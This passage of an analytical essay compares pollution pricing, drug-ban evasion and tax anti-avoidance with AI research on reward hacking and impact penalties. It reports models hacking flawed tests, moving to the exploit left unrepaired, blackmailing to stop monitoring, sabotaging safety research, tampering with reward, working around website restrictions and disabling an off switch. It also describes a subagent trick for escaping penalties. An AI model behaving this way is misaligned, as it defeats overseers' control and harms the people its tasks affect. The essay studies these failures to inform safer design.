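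The American market in sulphur dioxide permits is the best-known case of a pollution price that largely worked. It grew out of how electricity companies responded to 1970s limits on sulphur dioxide near power plants. They built more than 400 tall chimneys, which cleared the local air by releasing the gas so high that it came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*).

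Congress responded in 1990 with a national limit on emissions. From 1995, the government gave the dirtiest plants permits to emit a set number of tons, and in 2000 it extended the system to nearly all plants that burned fossil fuels. A plant could sell any permits it did not need, so each ton it emitted cost it the price of a permit. Monitors measured emissions continuously, and almost every plant stayed within its permits. Those that did not paid a fine of $2,000 for each excess ton.

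Power plants' emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 million to 10.2 million tons, while the electricity they generated from coal rose by 25%. Estimates of the cost saving compared with conventional rules range from 15% to 90%. Building a taller chimney no longer helped a plant comply, because it needed a permit for every ton it emitted, wherever the pollution landed.

The scheme also reduced a harm that its designers had barely considered. They wanted to protect forests and lakes from acid, but those benefits were fairly small, in part because damaged ecosystems recover slowly. Sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that people breathe in, and most of the evidence of their danger appeared after Congress had passed the law. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates that put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, more than 95% of them from better health, against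 costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Reducing the listed harm also reduced the unlisted one here, but nobody had planned this, and the designers could also have missed a harm that the scheme increased.

Trading did move some pollution to places where it caused more harm. A permit allowed one ton of sulphur dioxide anywhere in the country, although a ton does more harm where more people breathe it. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, estimated that health damage in 2002 was $2.1 billion higher than if plants had not traded permits, because plants in the West sold them to plants in the more crowded East. They also estimated that costs were $200 million lower and health damage $170 million lower than under a uniform standard with the same total emissions. So the scheme was worth having, but a price that varied with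 location could have done more good.

The permits may also have added to water pollution. Legal Planet's *Taking A Data-Driven Tour of Air Pollution Law* reports that some plants installed expensive scrubbers when they could have complied more cheaply, for instance by burning coal with less sulphur. The law encouraged scrubbers in order to protect mines that produced high-sulphur coal. Scrubbers that used water would have left the same kind of waste as at the plant near Pittsburgh.

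### Why one price worked better

The two schemes differed most in what they priced. The permit market charged for each ton of sulphur dioxide that left the chimney. The number of permits was fixed, so a plant gained nothing by making extra sulphur dioxide and then removing it. The credit scheme paid for the gap between what a factory released and what it would supposedly have released otherwise, and the factory could widen that gap by making more waste.

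Measurement is only part of the explanation. Inspectors correctly verified how many tons of HFC-23 the factories destroyed, but they could not verify what the factories would have done without the credits. If a regulator paid an AI company for every dangerous capability it removed from a model, the company could exploit the same weakness by training models with more dangerous capabilities to remove.

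Power plants also benefited from railway deregulation in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which made it much cheaper to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the eastern states. By the time the permits arrived, many plants could comply by switching to this coal. Again, a plan C was profitable enough to be chosen, for reasons unrelated to the price on harm.

In all these cases, the companies chose among existing harms that somebody could have measured. A regulator in 1990, for example, could have asked what scrubbers would do to rivers. With drugs, though, the alternatives keep changing.

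### From fentanyls to nitazenes and orphines

Drug laws traditionally list the substances they ban. A chemist can often alter a banned molecule slightly without losing its effect, and the new version is legal until the government adds it to the list. Many governments have therefore banned whole classes of substances that share a chemical structure.

In May 2019 China, which had been a major source of fentanyls, banned this whole family of powerful synthetic opioids. Much of the trade then shifted to Chinese suppliers selling the raw chemicals and Mexican traffickers making the fentanyl. Around the same time, a different family of opioids, the nitazenes, began to appear in illegal markets. A Swiss company had developed nitazenes in the 1950s but never sold them as medicines. They act on the same brain receptors as fentanyl but have a different structure, so a ban on fentanyls does not cover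 them.

In July 2025 China banned nitazenes as a class. In May 2026 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime reported that laboratories had since detected more orphines, a third family of opioids with a different structure (UNODC, 2026). The most common, cychlorphine, is more potent than fentanyl. Ten countries had reported it, and laboratories had found it in 182 drug seizures and 78 fatal overdoses. The agency described cychlorphine's appearance as consistent with "adaptive substitution", its term for replacing one drug with another as conditions change.

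The substitute, cychlorphine, may be more dangerous than the drug it replaces. Dealers have mixed it into fentanyl, heroin, cocaine and fake prescription pills. Standard test strips and routine urine tests are not expected to detect it, so users and doctors may not know it is there.

China's ban cannot be the only cause, because cychlorphine had been spreading since 2024. Suppliers might have expected the ban, or reacted to earlier controls on nitazenes in other countries. They also have reasons to switch opioids that have little to do with any list. More potent drugs are easier to smuggle because they take up less space, and an ingredient may become scarce. Some of the increase may come from laboratories that have learned what to look for. UNODC cautions that its figures on synthetic opioids depend on each country's laboratories, surveillance and reporting. Most of the 78 people who died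 with cychlorphine in their blood had also taken other drugs, so it may not have killed all of them.

The wider market changes just as quickly. By August, countries had reported 1,525 new psychoactive substances since monitoring began (UNODC, 2026). They reported 698 in the 2025/6 period, 110 of them for the first time. A new substance lasts less than two years on average in a national market, so a government that took two years to ban each one would often ban substances that dealers had already abandoned.

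These totals do not show how many of the substances exist because of a ban. Some sellers want novelty for its own sake, and many of the 110 may have gone on sale well before a laboratory identified them. The sequence from fentanyls to nitazenes to orphines is stronger evidence that bans lead to new drugs, because each family has a similar effect and falls just outside the previous definition. The chemists' search for these drugs resembles the "nearest unblocked strategy" that Armstrong described for AI systems. A published definition helps them by specifying exactly which structures to avoid.

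Although the molecules were new, everyone already knew that strong opioids could stop people breathing. A charge on deaths would have covered the molecules missing from the lists, if courts could have found the sellers and made them pay. The drug trade is therefore good evidence that optimisers can produce new causes of a known harm faster than governments can list them, but weaker evidence that they will find a kind of harm nobody has thought of.

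### Class definitions and blanket bans

In 2016, Germany and the United Kingdom both tried to ban new drugs before chemists could make them. Germany's New Psychoactive Substances Act bans groups of substances defined by chemical structure. The British Psychoactive Substances Act goes further and bans supplying any substance for its effect on the mind, with exceptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and a few others.

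The German approach makes the law harder to evade, since a small change to a molecule usually leaves it inside the group. But when Germany extended the law in 2019 to cover 1P-LSD, a close relative of LSD, online shops began to sell other relatives that the wording missed. The government extended the definitions again, and the shops again switched to other substances. A class definition is still a list, though a longer one, and chemists can also leave the class altogether, as they did with the orphines.

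Under the British law, changing a drug's chemical structure no longer makes it legal to sell. The Home Office, the ministry responsible, reviewed the law in 2018 and found that open sale had largely ended. Hundreds of shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs, and fewer people in the general population used them. But street dealers had taken over much of the supply, and use remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners. The ban worked best on shops, since a dealer who already sold heroin had little reason to care whether a new opioid was legal.

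New opioids have continued to reach both countries. UNODC notes that Germany's early warning system has issued a message about cychlorphine, and that another synthetic opioid has appeared in German vaping products. All the deaths linked to cychlorphine in UNODC's toxicology data occurred in the United States and the United Kingdom. This doesn't show that the new laws failed, because nobody knows what would have happened under the old ones. Both countries import drugs, and a national law has limited influence on a chemist abroad who supplies many markets.

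The British government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs has recommended adding the orphines to the country's older drug laws, both by class definition and as individual substances, as Britain has already done for nitazenes. A blanket ban already covers every new drug, but its maximum sentence for supply is seven years, compared with life for the most serious listed drugs, and it does not make simple possession an offence outside prison. A dealer who moves from a listed opioid to an unlisted one therefore still faces a lower expected penalty.

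## Whether AI systems shift to harms that are not penalised

Banks, factories and drug makers relied on people to find options that the rules did not cover. An AI system can search for these options itself. Researchers can test whether a penalty on one harm leads to more of another by running the same system many times under different penalties. Nobody could do this with a bank.

### What a direct test would look like

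Suppose researchers train AI agents to run a simulated shop and score them on profit. The agents can raise profit by the same amount by deleting bad reviews or by selling customers' addresses. The researchers train one group with no penalties, a second with a penalty for deleting reviews, and a third with penalties for both.

If the second group sells addresses more often than the first, the penalty has caused a shift. If it sells them less often, the harms are complements, perhaps because the agents have learned from the penalty to treat customers fairly in general. The third group shows whether agents turn to honest trading once neither trick is profitable.

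No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to be a full version of this test. The closest involves computer programming, where researchers can easily check whether a model has really done the job.

### Blocking two exploits out of three

Most of the evidence concerns reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. It can arise in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks many times and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more common. For example, if automatic tests score the programs a model writes, the model can score well by solving the problems or by tricking the tests.

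In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a mid-sized coding model on about 3,200 problems, using tests with three deliberate flaws. A program could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any answer, by quitting before the tests could fail it, or by tampering with the test settings. The researchers kept a complete set of tests to identify hacks, which they defined as programs that scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

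After 180 training steps, about 40% of the model's answers were hacks. The researchers then made three copies of the model and repaired two of the flaws for each, leaving a different one open. Sixty steps later, 49% to 61% of each copy's answers exploited the remaining flaw, and these made up 85% to 91% of its hacks. Without repairs, hacks of all kinds levelled off at a total of about 65% of answers. Unless many answers used two exploits at once, at most one exploit could have reached 49% within that total, so at least two of the three became more common than they would have been without the repairs.

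This is a shift, although the researchers repaired flaws instead of charging for them. Repairing a flaw affects the score much like a penalty that cancels the gain from cheating. But the model had already trained for 180 steps with all three flaws open, so it switched to a readily available alternative, as Irish car buyers did, and did not have to discover a new one. The harm was also mild, since it only produced programs that did not work.

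In another copy, the researchers replaced the flawed tests with the complete ones. Hacks fell from 40% of answers to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while real solutions rose to nearly half. The model mostly stopped cheating once no form of cheating was rewarded, just as the company in the three-plan example would choose plan C if the price covered both harms.

But the model retained its ability to cheat. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps on the complete ones, hacks reached 25% of answers in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. A developer who closes every known gap may therefore see good behaviour for a while, then a rapid return to cheating when a new gap opens.

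### Penalising exploits during training

Penalties can work well when they apply to any kind of cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers subtracted a fixed amount from a model's score whenever they detected a hack, and the model's true performance recovered and kept improving throughout training. They could do this because they had the true results, or at least knew which answers were hacks. Such a penalty is closer to strict liability than to a list of penalised harms. Wong and Engels (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, penalised hacks that an automated monitor flagged, and some versions returned cheating to its level before training.

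Developers often cannot check the true result, for instance when training a model to write stories or counsel patients, so they may rely on a reward model trained on people's preferences. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that detects bad habits as they develop during training and penalises them. Without these penalties, habits that the reward model scored highly spread to most of the trained model's responses. The penalties allowed training to continue for longer and produce better, less formulaic writing.

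This amounts to updating the list, as Ireland did with its NOx charge, but within a single training run. The method can penalise a habit only after it appears in the model's answers, which would be too late for an irreversible harm.

### Simulated laws and fines

Real laws have more gaps than a set of programming tests. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes people had found and documented. They removed the later amendments and trained a language model to write plans that scored well under the original rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan succeeded by exploiting a loophole, they added a rule against it and continued training.

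The model's plans exploited 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments addressed. When the same model wrote as many plans without any training or new rules, they exploited 54%. One simulation rewarded a traveller for reaching a destination as cheaply as possible. One of the model's plans was to buy a cheaper ticket to somewhere further away and get off at the stopover. That plan matched nine of the ten amendments on the researchers' list for airline tickets.

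In five of the simulations, Liu and colleagues trained the model for 100 rounds instead of 10. Its best scores came early, but it kept finding new loopholes until the end, even as earlier ones were closed. Some later plans reworked an old trick to comply with the wording of the new rule, much as German shops replaced one relative of LSD with another.

The experiment encouraged this search by giving a score of zero to plans that broke a new rule and a bonus to plans that beat the previous best. Another AI model simulated the consequences and judged which plans matched real loopholes. It agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can find loopholes when training encourages it to, but weaker evidence about how often this would happen in ordinary use.

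Liu and colleagues also multiplied the scoring rules' penalties for listed harms by factors from 0 to 20. Higher penalties delayed the model's first successful loophole, but it still found most of the historical loopholes when penalties were 20 times their original level.

This result suggests that raising existing penalties does little to protect against loopholes, but it does not show a shift. The model found about as many loopholes when the penalties were zero as when they were higher, whereas a shift would mean that it exploited more under higher penalties. The researchers measured which loopholes the model found at least once, not how often it used each one, so they could have missed a change in how much it relied on them.

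Business simulations that include fines could provide a better test. In *Business Arena* (2026), AI agents run companies in an online marketplace and pay fines if they trade without the required approvals. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 committed no fined violations. MiniMax M2.5, a weaker model, averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 violations and $39,650.

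The stronger models may have respected the rules, or they may have been better at maximising profit after fines. Either would lead to few violations, so to tell which is true, researchers would have to give the agents a way to profit from harming customers without being fined.

*Institutional AI* (2026) simulates a market where AI-run firms pay penalties for colluding. A notice tells the firms which signs of collusion the regulator monitors, such as dividing up the market for long periods. Researchers could also use this simulation to test directly whether firms shift to harms that are not penalised, by leaving one profitable form of collusion off the notice and comparing how often firms use it with and without the penalties.

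### When cheating spreads to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat can also start to misbehave in ways unrelated to the original task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. Jose and Stastny (2026) write in *Shallow Beliefs* that models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research.

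The most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to wider misconduct. This suggests that the spread from cheating to other misconduct depends on what the model has learned to associate with cheating, not only on the reward it receives.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that correct programs failed. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then gave the models opportunities for other misconduct, such as blackmailing someone to stop a new monitoring system, or framing a colleague so that a company would expand its use of AI. Misconduct increased as cheating did, but it did not increase in models that never learned to cheat.

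Telling the model that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the effect here too. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from this. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the idea beforehand by training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as useful to developers. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, but after it learned to cheat, its misconduct was worse than that of models that had not read the documents. Its scores on a combined measure ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

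In these experiments, cheating and other misconduct rise and fall together, so a penalty that stopped the cheating would also prevent harms that nobody had penalised. But Beigi and colleagues found that repairing two of three flaws mostly moved the cheating to the third. If models that cheat in one way are as likely to misbehave elsewhere as models that cheat in several, repairing only some of the flaws might prevent very little of the other misconduct.

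### Whether trained models seek reward

The blackmail in these tests earned the models no reward in training, so a pure optimiser of the training score would have had no particular reason to learn it. Other models fit the definition of an optimiser better. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, a later Anthropic project, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulated tests, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its own reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, and its misconduct seemed to serve the task it was being scored on.

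OpenAI's alignment blog calls a model reward-seeking if it forms a picture of whatever is grading it and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model would be the most likely to shift to harms that are not penalised.

Reinforcement learning may make models more prone to this behaviour. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models on the same multi-step tasks, which required software tools. The exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, which had undergone more reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on testing AI systems, calls this comparison suggestive. The comparison covers only one family of models, and rates from different tests are not comparable because some tests offer more chances to cheat.

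### Working around restrictions on real websites

Similar behaviour has occurred outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

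Anthropic called most of the cases "persistence". In these cases, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

When a restriction blocked the obvious route, the model looked for another way to achieve the same goal, and the people who set the restriction had not ruled that one out. These cases only partly resemble a shift to unpenalised harms, because a restriction is not a price and the blocked action was not necessarily harmful. But an agent with a strong enough tendency to finish its task might respond to a penalty in the same way.

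Nobody has published how often Claude stopped when it met a restriction, so these cases do not give a rate. More serious incidents seem to be very rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others as severe. In all four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything comparable, so the rate among those that did would be higher.

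### How far broad principles extend

The best reason to doubt that AI systems will shift to unpenalised harms is that developers do not train them only on scores. Developers also teach language models broad principles, such as honesty and avoiding harm, and a model that follows these may refuse a harmful action even if no rule mentions it. Such a model would not sell the shop's customer addresses, because selling them is wrong whether or not the sale is penalised.

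Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of tests. After they trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system resisted a very similar temptation, the rate fell only to 15%.

Examples in which the system also explained the ethics of its choice lowered the rate to about 3%. Conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice worked just as well with far less data, even though the model never had to resist temptation itself in them.

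Training on a list of known temptations worked less well than training on principles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations similar to the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than later models that had learned more from principles. Kutasov and colleagues observe that developers cannot train a model on every situation in which it might do wrong.

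These results partly support Armstrong's hope that a system could learn a general rule from particular cases. The rule it learns may depend on the documents it was trained on beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both identical training in good behaviour, and the models ended up with different values.

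Models can also pass tests for familiar kinds of misconduct and still fail in other ways. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but describes four further kinds of failure, including altering records and hiding a change to a program. This does not show that training against blackmail caused these failures, because researchers may simply have tested for more kinds of misconduct.

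### Whether principles survive reward for breaking them

Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training did not deliberately reward the model for breaking its principles. Unlisted harms are a harder case because causing them may raise the model's score.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model from OpenAI. They first taught it a short constitution that included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests, but only those rewritten as maths problems. For comparison, they gave the original model the same rewards.

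After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this type, up from 8% at the start, compared with 60% for models with the constitution. By 120 steps, the difference had almost disappeared. When the researchers also rewarded the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate at 120 steps was 65%. The delay was about the same in models that had learned a constitution without the rule against harm, so the rule cannot explain it.

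The constitution did change how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because a blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. The trained models still remembered their principles but had learned to interpret them narrowly enough to earn the reward.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks. Models that had learned never to game an evaluation still learned to cheat, and additional training on questions about the constitution did not reduce the cheating. But on tasks that involved writing text instead of programs, these models cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training.

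Khursheed and colleagues used one small model and rewarded bad behaviour far more consistently than a developer would by accident. Larger models with more thorough training might resist for longer. But results from the simulated laws suggest that other models have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues found that models often refused when asked directly to find loopholes, but almost never refused when asked to earn the highest score under the rules, even though their plans exploited the same kinds of loopholes.

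Principles may therefore protect most against harms that bring no advantage, and less against those that training repeatedly rewards. Penalising listed harms can make an unlisted harm advantageous, so that training begins to reward it. If selling customers' addresses earns less than deleting reviews, an agent has little reason to learn to sell addresses until deleting reviews is penalised.

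## Ways to cover harms that nobody listed

A penalty for selling customers' addresses would stop that practice, but not harmful ones that nobody listed. Regulators and designers can also try to cover harms without naming them. They can charge for any damage that occurs, outlaw moves that serve only to escape a rule, penalise an AI system for how much it changes the world, or make the agent ask permission before acting.

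### Liability for any harm that occurs

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues for liability over a tax on AI risk by comparing AI with climate change. A carbon tax is practical because carbon dioxide emissions are easy to measure, whereas tracing a particular flood to one emitter is extremely difficult. Weil expects a tax on AI risk to be hard to set because nobody can say how much a given decision by a developer adds to the total risk. But he expects that people injured by an AI system can often trace the injury to that system and the company behind it.

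In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil says the key advantage of liability is that nobody in government has to know in advance which steps would make a system safe. The companies have most of the expertise, and liability gives them a reason to use it. Strict liability also rewards a company for finding new safety measures, while a negligence rule mostly requires established ones.

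Ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company. Weil proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's loss. He would apply them when a system causes harm that the company can pay for, but in a way that suggests the system could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants ill, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants receives $20 million in punitive damages,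 200 times the ordinary award.

That multiplier charges for the whole risk only if a case like this was bound to occur. In general, the award has to be:

punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm ÷ chance of a survivable case

If one such deployment in ten led to a lawsuit, a company facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay $200 million, a tenth of what it should. To correct this, the award would have to rise to $20 billion. If the chance of a lawsuit were one in a thousand, the award would have to be $2 trillion, four times the value of the $500 billion company in the earlier example.

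Some catastrophes may come without warning. An AI system might behave well until it is powerful enough to succeed at something catastrophic, or it might help a single customer make a single pathogen. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if developers expect few survivable cases, though he sees no strong reason to think this likely. The 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems suggest that some kinds of failure do come with warnings, but they provide no information about failures that come without them.

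Punitive damages could also shift risk elsewhere, because they make near misses very expensive. The company might keep its system out of clinical trials, where victims sue, and leave it in charge of computer networks, where its deceptions could go unnoticed for longer. Weil would therefore set higher awards when precautions against the actual injury would also have done more to reduce the risk of catastrophe. To apply this rule, a court has to understand why the system failed.

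The jury must also put a number on a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil replies that regulation needs such an estimate too, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes it after seeing how the system failed. Errors in individual cases are tolerable as long as juries are not biased in one direction, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. This is a fair answer to random error, but if experts on both sides share a blind spot, every jury will have it as well.

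Current American law presents two obstacles to this use of punitive damages. Courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, which few victims of AI could prove. The US Supreme Court has also said that few awards far above nine times the ordinary damages will satisfy the Constitution, so a multiplier of 200 would probably fail. A legislature could remove the first obstacle much more easily than the second.

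Even a reformed law would not cover every harm. Suppose a company publishes a model, foreign rivals learn from it, and a competitor under pressure then rushes out a dangerous system. Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold the first company liable and suggests regulating the release of such models directly.

Weil argues that strict liability discourages a product only when its risks exceed its expected benefits. This holds if the developer collects most of those benefits. The developer of a cheap diagnostic tool might collect so little that it withdraws the tool, even though patients would have gained more than they risked. Weil would subsidise such products openly rather than excuse their developers from paying for harm. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could even hurt the people it protects if it raises their cost of insuring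 against injury by more than the added safety is worth.

### General clauses against avoidance

Tax authorities have long dealt with taxpayers who search for gaps in the rules. Many countries now have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authority refuse a tax benefit even if the taxpayer has followed every specific rule. The authority typically has to show that the arrangement had little purpose besides saving tax, or that it defeated the purpose of the law.

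An American case from 1935, Gregory v. Helvering, shows how such reasoning works. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares. If the company had handed them to her directly, she would have paid tax on a dividend. Instead she set up a second company, moved the shares into it and dissolved it within days, so that she would receive the shares and pay only the lower tax on capital gains. Each step matched the wording of the law on company reorganisations, but the Supreme Court ignored the second company because it had no business purpose.

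A clause of this kind might have covered the banks' conduits, because it would have let regulators charge for the risk the banks had kept. Britain's blanket ban on new drugs similarly defines a product by its purpose instead of its chemistry.

Evidence from tax law suggests that general clauses have some effect. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, followed 517 Chinese firms from 2006 to 2010 and found that they avoided less tax after China introduced its general rule on 1 January 2008. The same reform also cut the standard rate of company tax from 33% to 25%, which gave most firms less to gain from avoidance, so the drop cannot be attributed to the rule alone. In comparisons across countries, companies also avoided less tax after a country adopted or strengthened a general rule.

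These clauses can deter legitimate activity. *Anti Tax Avoidance Rules and the Real Effects on Foreign Direct Investment* (2026) found that foreign investment grew more slowly after countries adopted anti-avoidance measures, including general rules. Some of the lost investment may have existed mainly to save tax. But a company with an honest plan has to guess whether an official will later call it abusive, and may take the plan elsewhere.

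A general clause works in tax law because the harm, lost revenue, is already known, and the clause catches new ways of causing it. It does much less about a new kind of harm. The Irish families who bought diesel cars under the CO2 tax did what the government wanted, and a judge who considered the tax's purpose would have approved. Similarly, the AI company that moves from plan A to plan B in the three-plan example complies with both the wording and the purpose of a charge on mistakes.

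The clause also depends on somebody noticing the arrangement and understanding it. Tax inspectors can reopen a company's accounts years later and collect what it owed, which works when money can repair the harm. When the harm is irreversible, a clause helps only if it deters the agent or if an inspector sees the plan before the agent carries it out.

### Charging for lost options

Designers can add a general penalty to an AI system's objective. An impact penalty lowers the system's score for any change it makes to the world, so the designers of a warehouse robot don't have to foresee that it might block a fire exit.

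Adding up physical changes would not work, since every movement disturbs something, and deciding which disturbances matter would bring back the list. Researchers have instead tried to measure how an action changes what the agent could do afterwards. One such measure is relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) developed in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*:

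penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s))

R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It equals γ raised to the number of steps required, where γ is slightly below 1, or zero if the agent can never reach s. The baseline is a comparison state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing.

Suppose a room has ten possible states and its vase is intact in five of them. Breaking the vase makes those five permanently unreachable, so the penalty is close to 0.5. Pushing a chair aside might add two steps to every journey, which carries a penalty of at most 0.02 if the discount factor γ is 0.99. The agent therefore learns to avoid breaking the vase more strongly than moving the chair, even though nobody has told it what a vase is.

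Krakovna and colleagues used small grid-based simulations to show that a penalty on side effects depends heavily on its baseline, the state against which the agent's effects are measured. An agent that compared the present with the starting state tried to prevent all irreversible change, including change that other people wanted. For example, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt that was carrying it to a hungry person. An agent that compared the present with a world in which it had never acted earned its reward by rescuing a vase from the belt, then put the vase back to be smashed, because that would have happened without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both faults.

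### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) use a related measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They give the agent a set of other goals, which it does not pursue, and charge it for changing how well it could pursue them. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's score is:

score = task reward − λ × average of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

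Qᵢ(action) is the highest total reward the agent could go on to earn from goal i after taking the action, and Qᵢ(nothing) is the same figure after waiting for one step. The number λ sets the price of impact. In this invented example, the agent can save time by pushing a box into a corner, from which it can never retrieve it:

| Other goal | Best future reward after waiting | Best future reward after pushing the box | Change |
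|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The average change is 3, so with λ at 0.5 the penalty is 1.5. If the shortcut adds only 1 to the task reward, the agent walks around the box. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that becomes much better at every goal has probably acquired power that its designers did not mean to give it.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds, each with a different side effect to avoid. They generated the other goals at random, and the agent still avoided the side effect in all five. In one world, the agent could disable its own off switch and carry on to its goal. A version that penalised only losses in the agent's ability to achieve the other goals did so, because staying switched on increased that ability. The full version, which also penalised gains, left the switch alone.

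A later test used SafeLife, a larger simulated world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which disturbing one cell can set off changes far away. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli report that a single random goal was enough for the agent to complete its tasks while avoiding many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

These experiments are good evidence that a penalty can cover harms that nobody named. But in each world, the harm also changed what the agent itself could do. An AI system that ruined strangers' health might still be as able to achieve all its own goals as before, and so incur no penalty. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) responds to this weakness with agents that take account of how their actions affect the future rewards of others in the same world. In grid worlds, these agents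 left others better able to act. However, designers must then specify who the others are and what they want, which brings back part of the problem of listing harms.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent could get around the penalty by building a second agent to pursue the task free of any penalty. The second agent would also restrict the first, so that the first agent's measured abilities hardly changed. The penalty would then be low even if the two agents together could do almost anything.

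The method also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is false for a system driving a car or running a power grid. And it penalises an agent only for changes that the agent can predict. If the agent can't predict that a chemical will poison a river, its estimates of future reward will not fall when it releases the chemical.

Newer work addresses some of these difficulties in theory. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) rewards an agent for keeping possible later tasks achievable, except those that would have become impossible anyway. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes the incentive to interfere with other people when the world contains no chance events. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes low impact one of five objectives, ranked in strict order of priority, alongside deferring to humans and keeping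 the off switch available. Nayebi proves a limit on the probability of a safety violation that holds even if the system has learned each objective slightly wrong. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate the objectives.

An impact penalty resembles the banks' leverage ratio because it depends on size, regardless of risk. It also has a similar drawback. Curing a disease or replacing a country's power stations would change what almost everyone could do, so an agent with a high λ would avoid both. Designers can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes useful, but the first setting low enough to allow a great benefit may also allow a great harm.

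### Prices against quantities

The remaining way is to forbid an action until somebody approves it, or to limit how much of it an agent may do. Weitzman asked in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) when such a limit works better than a tax.

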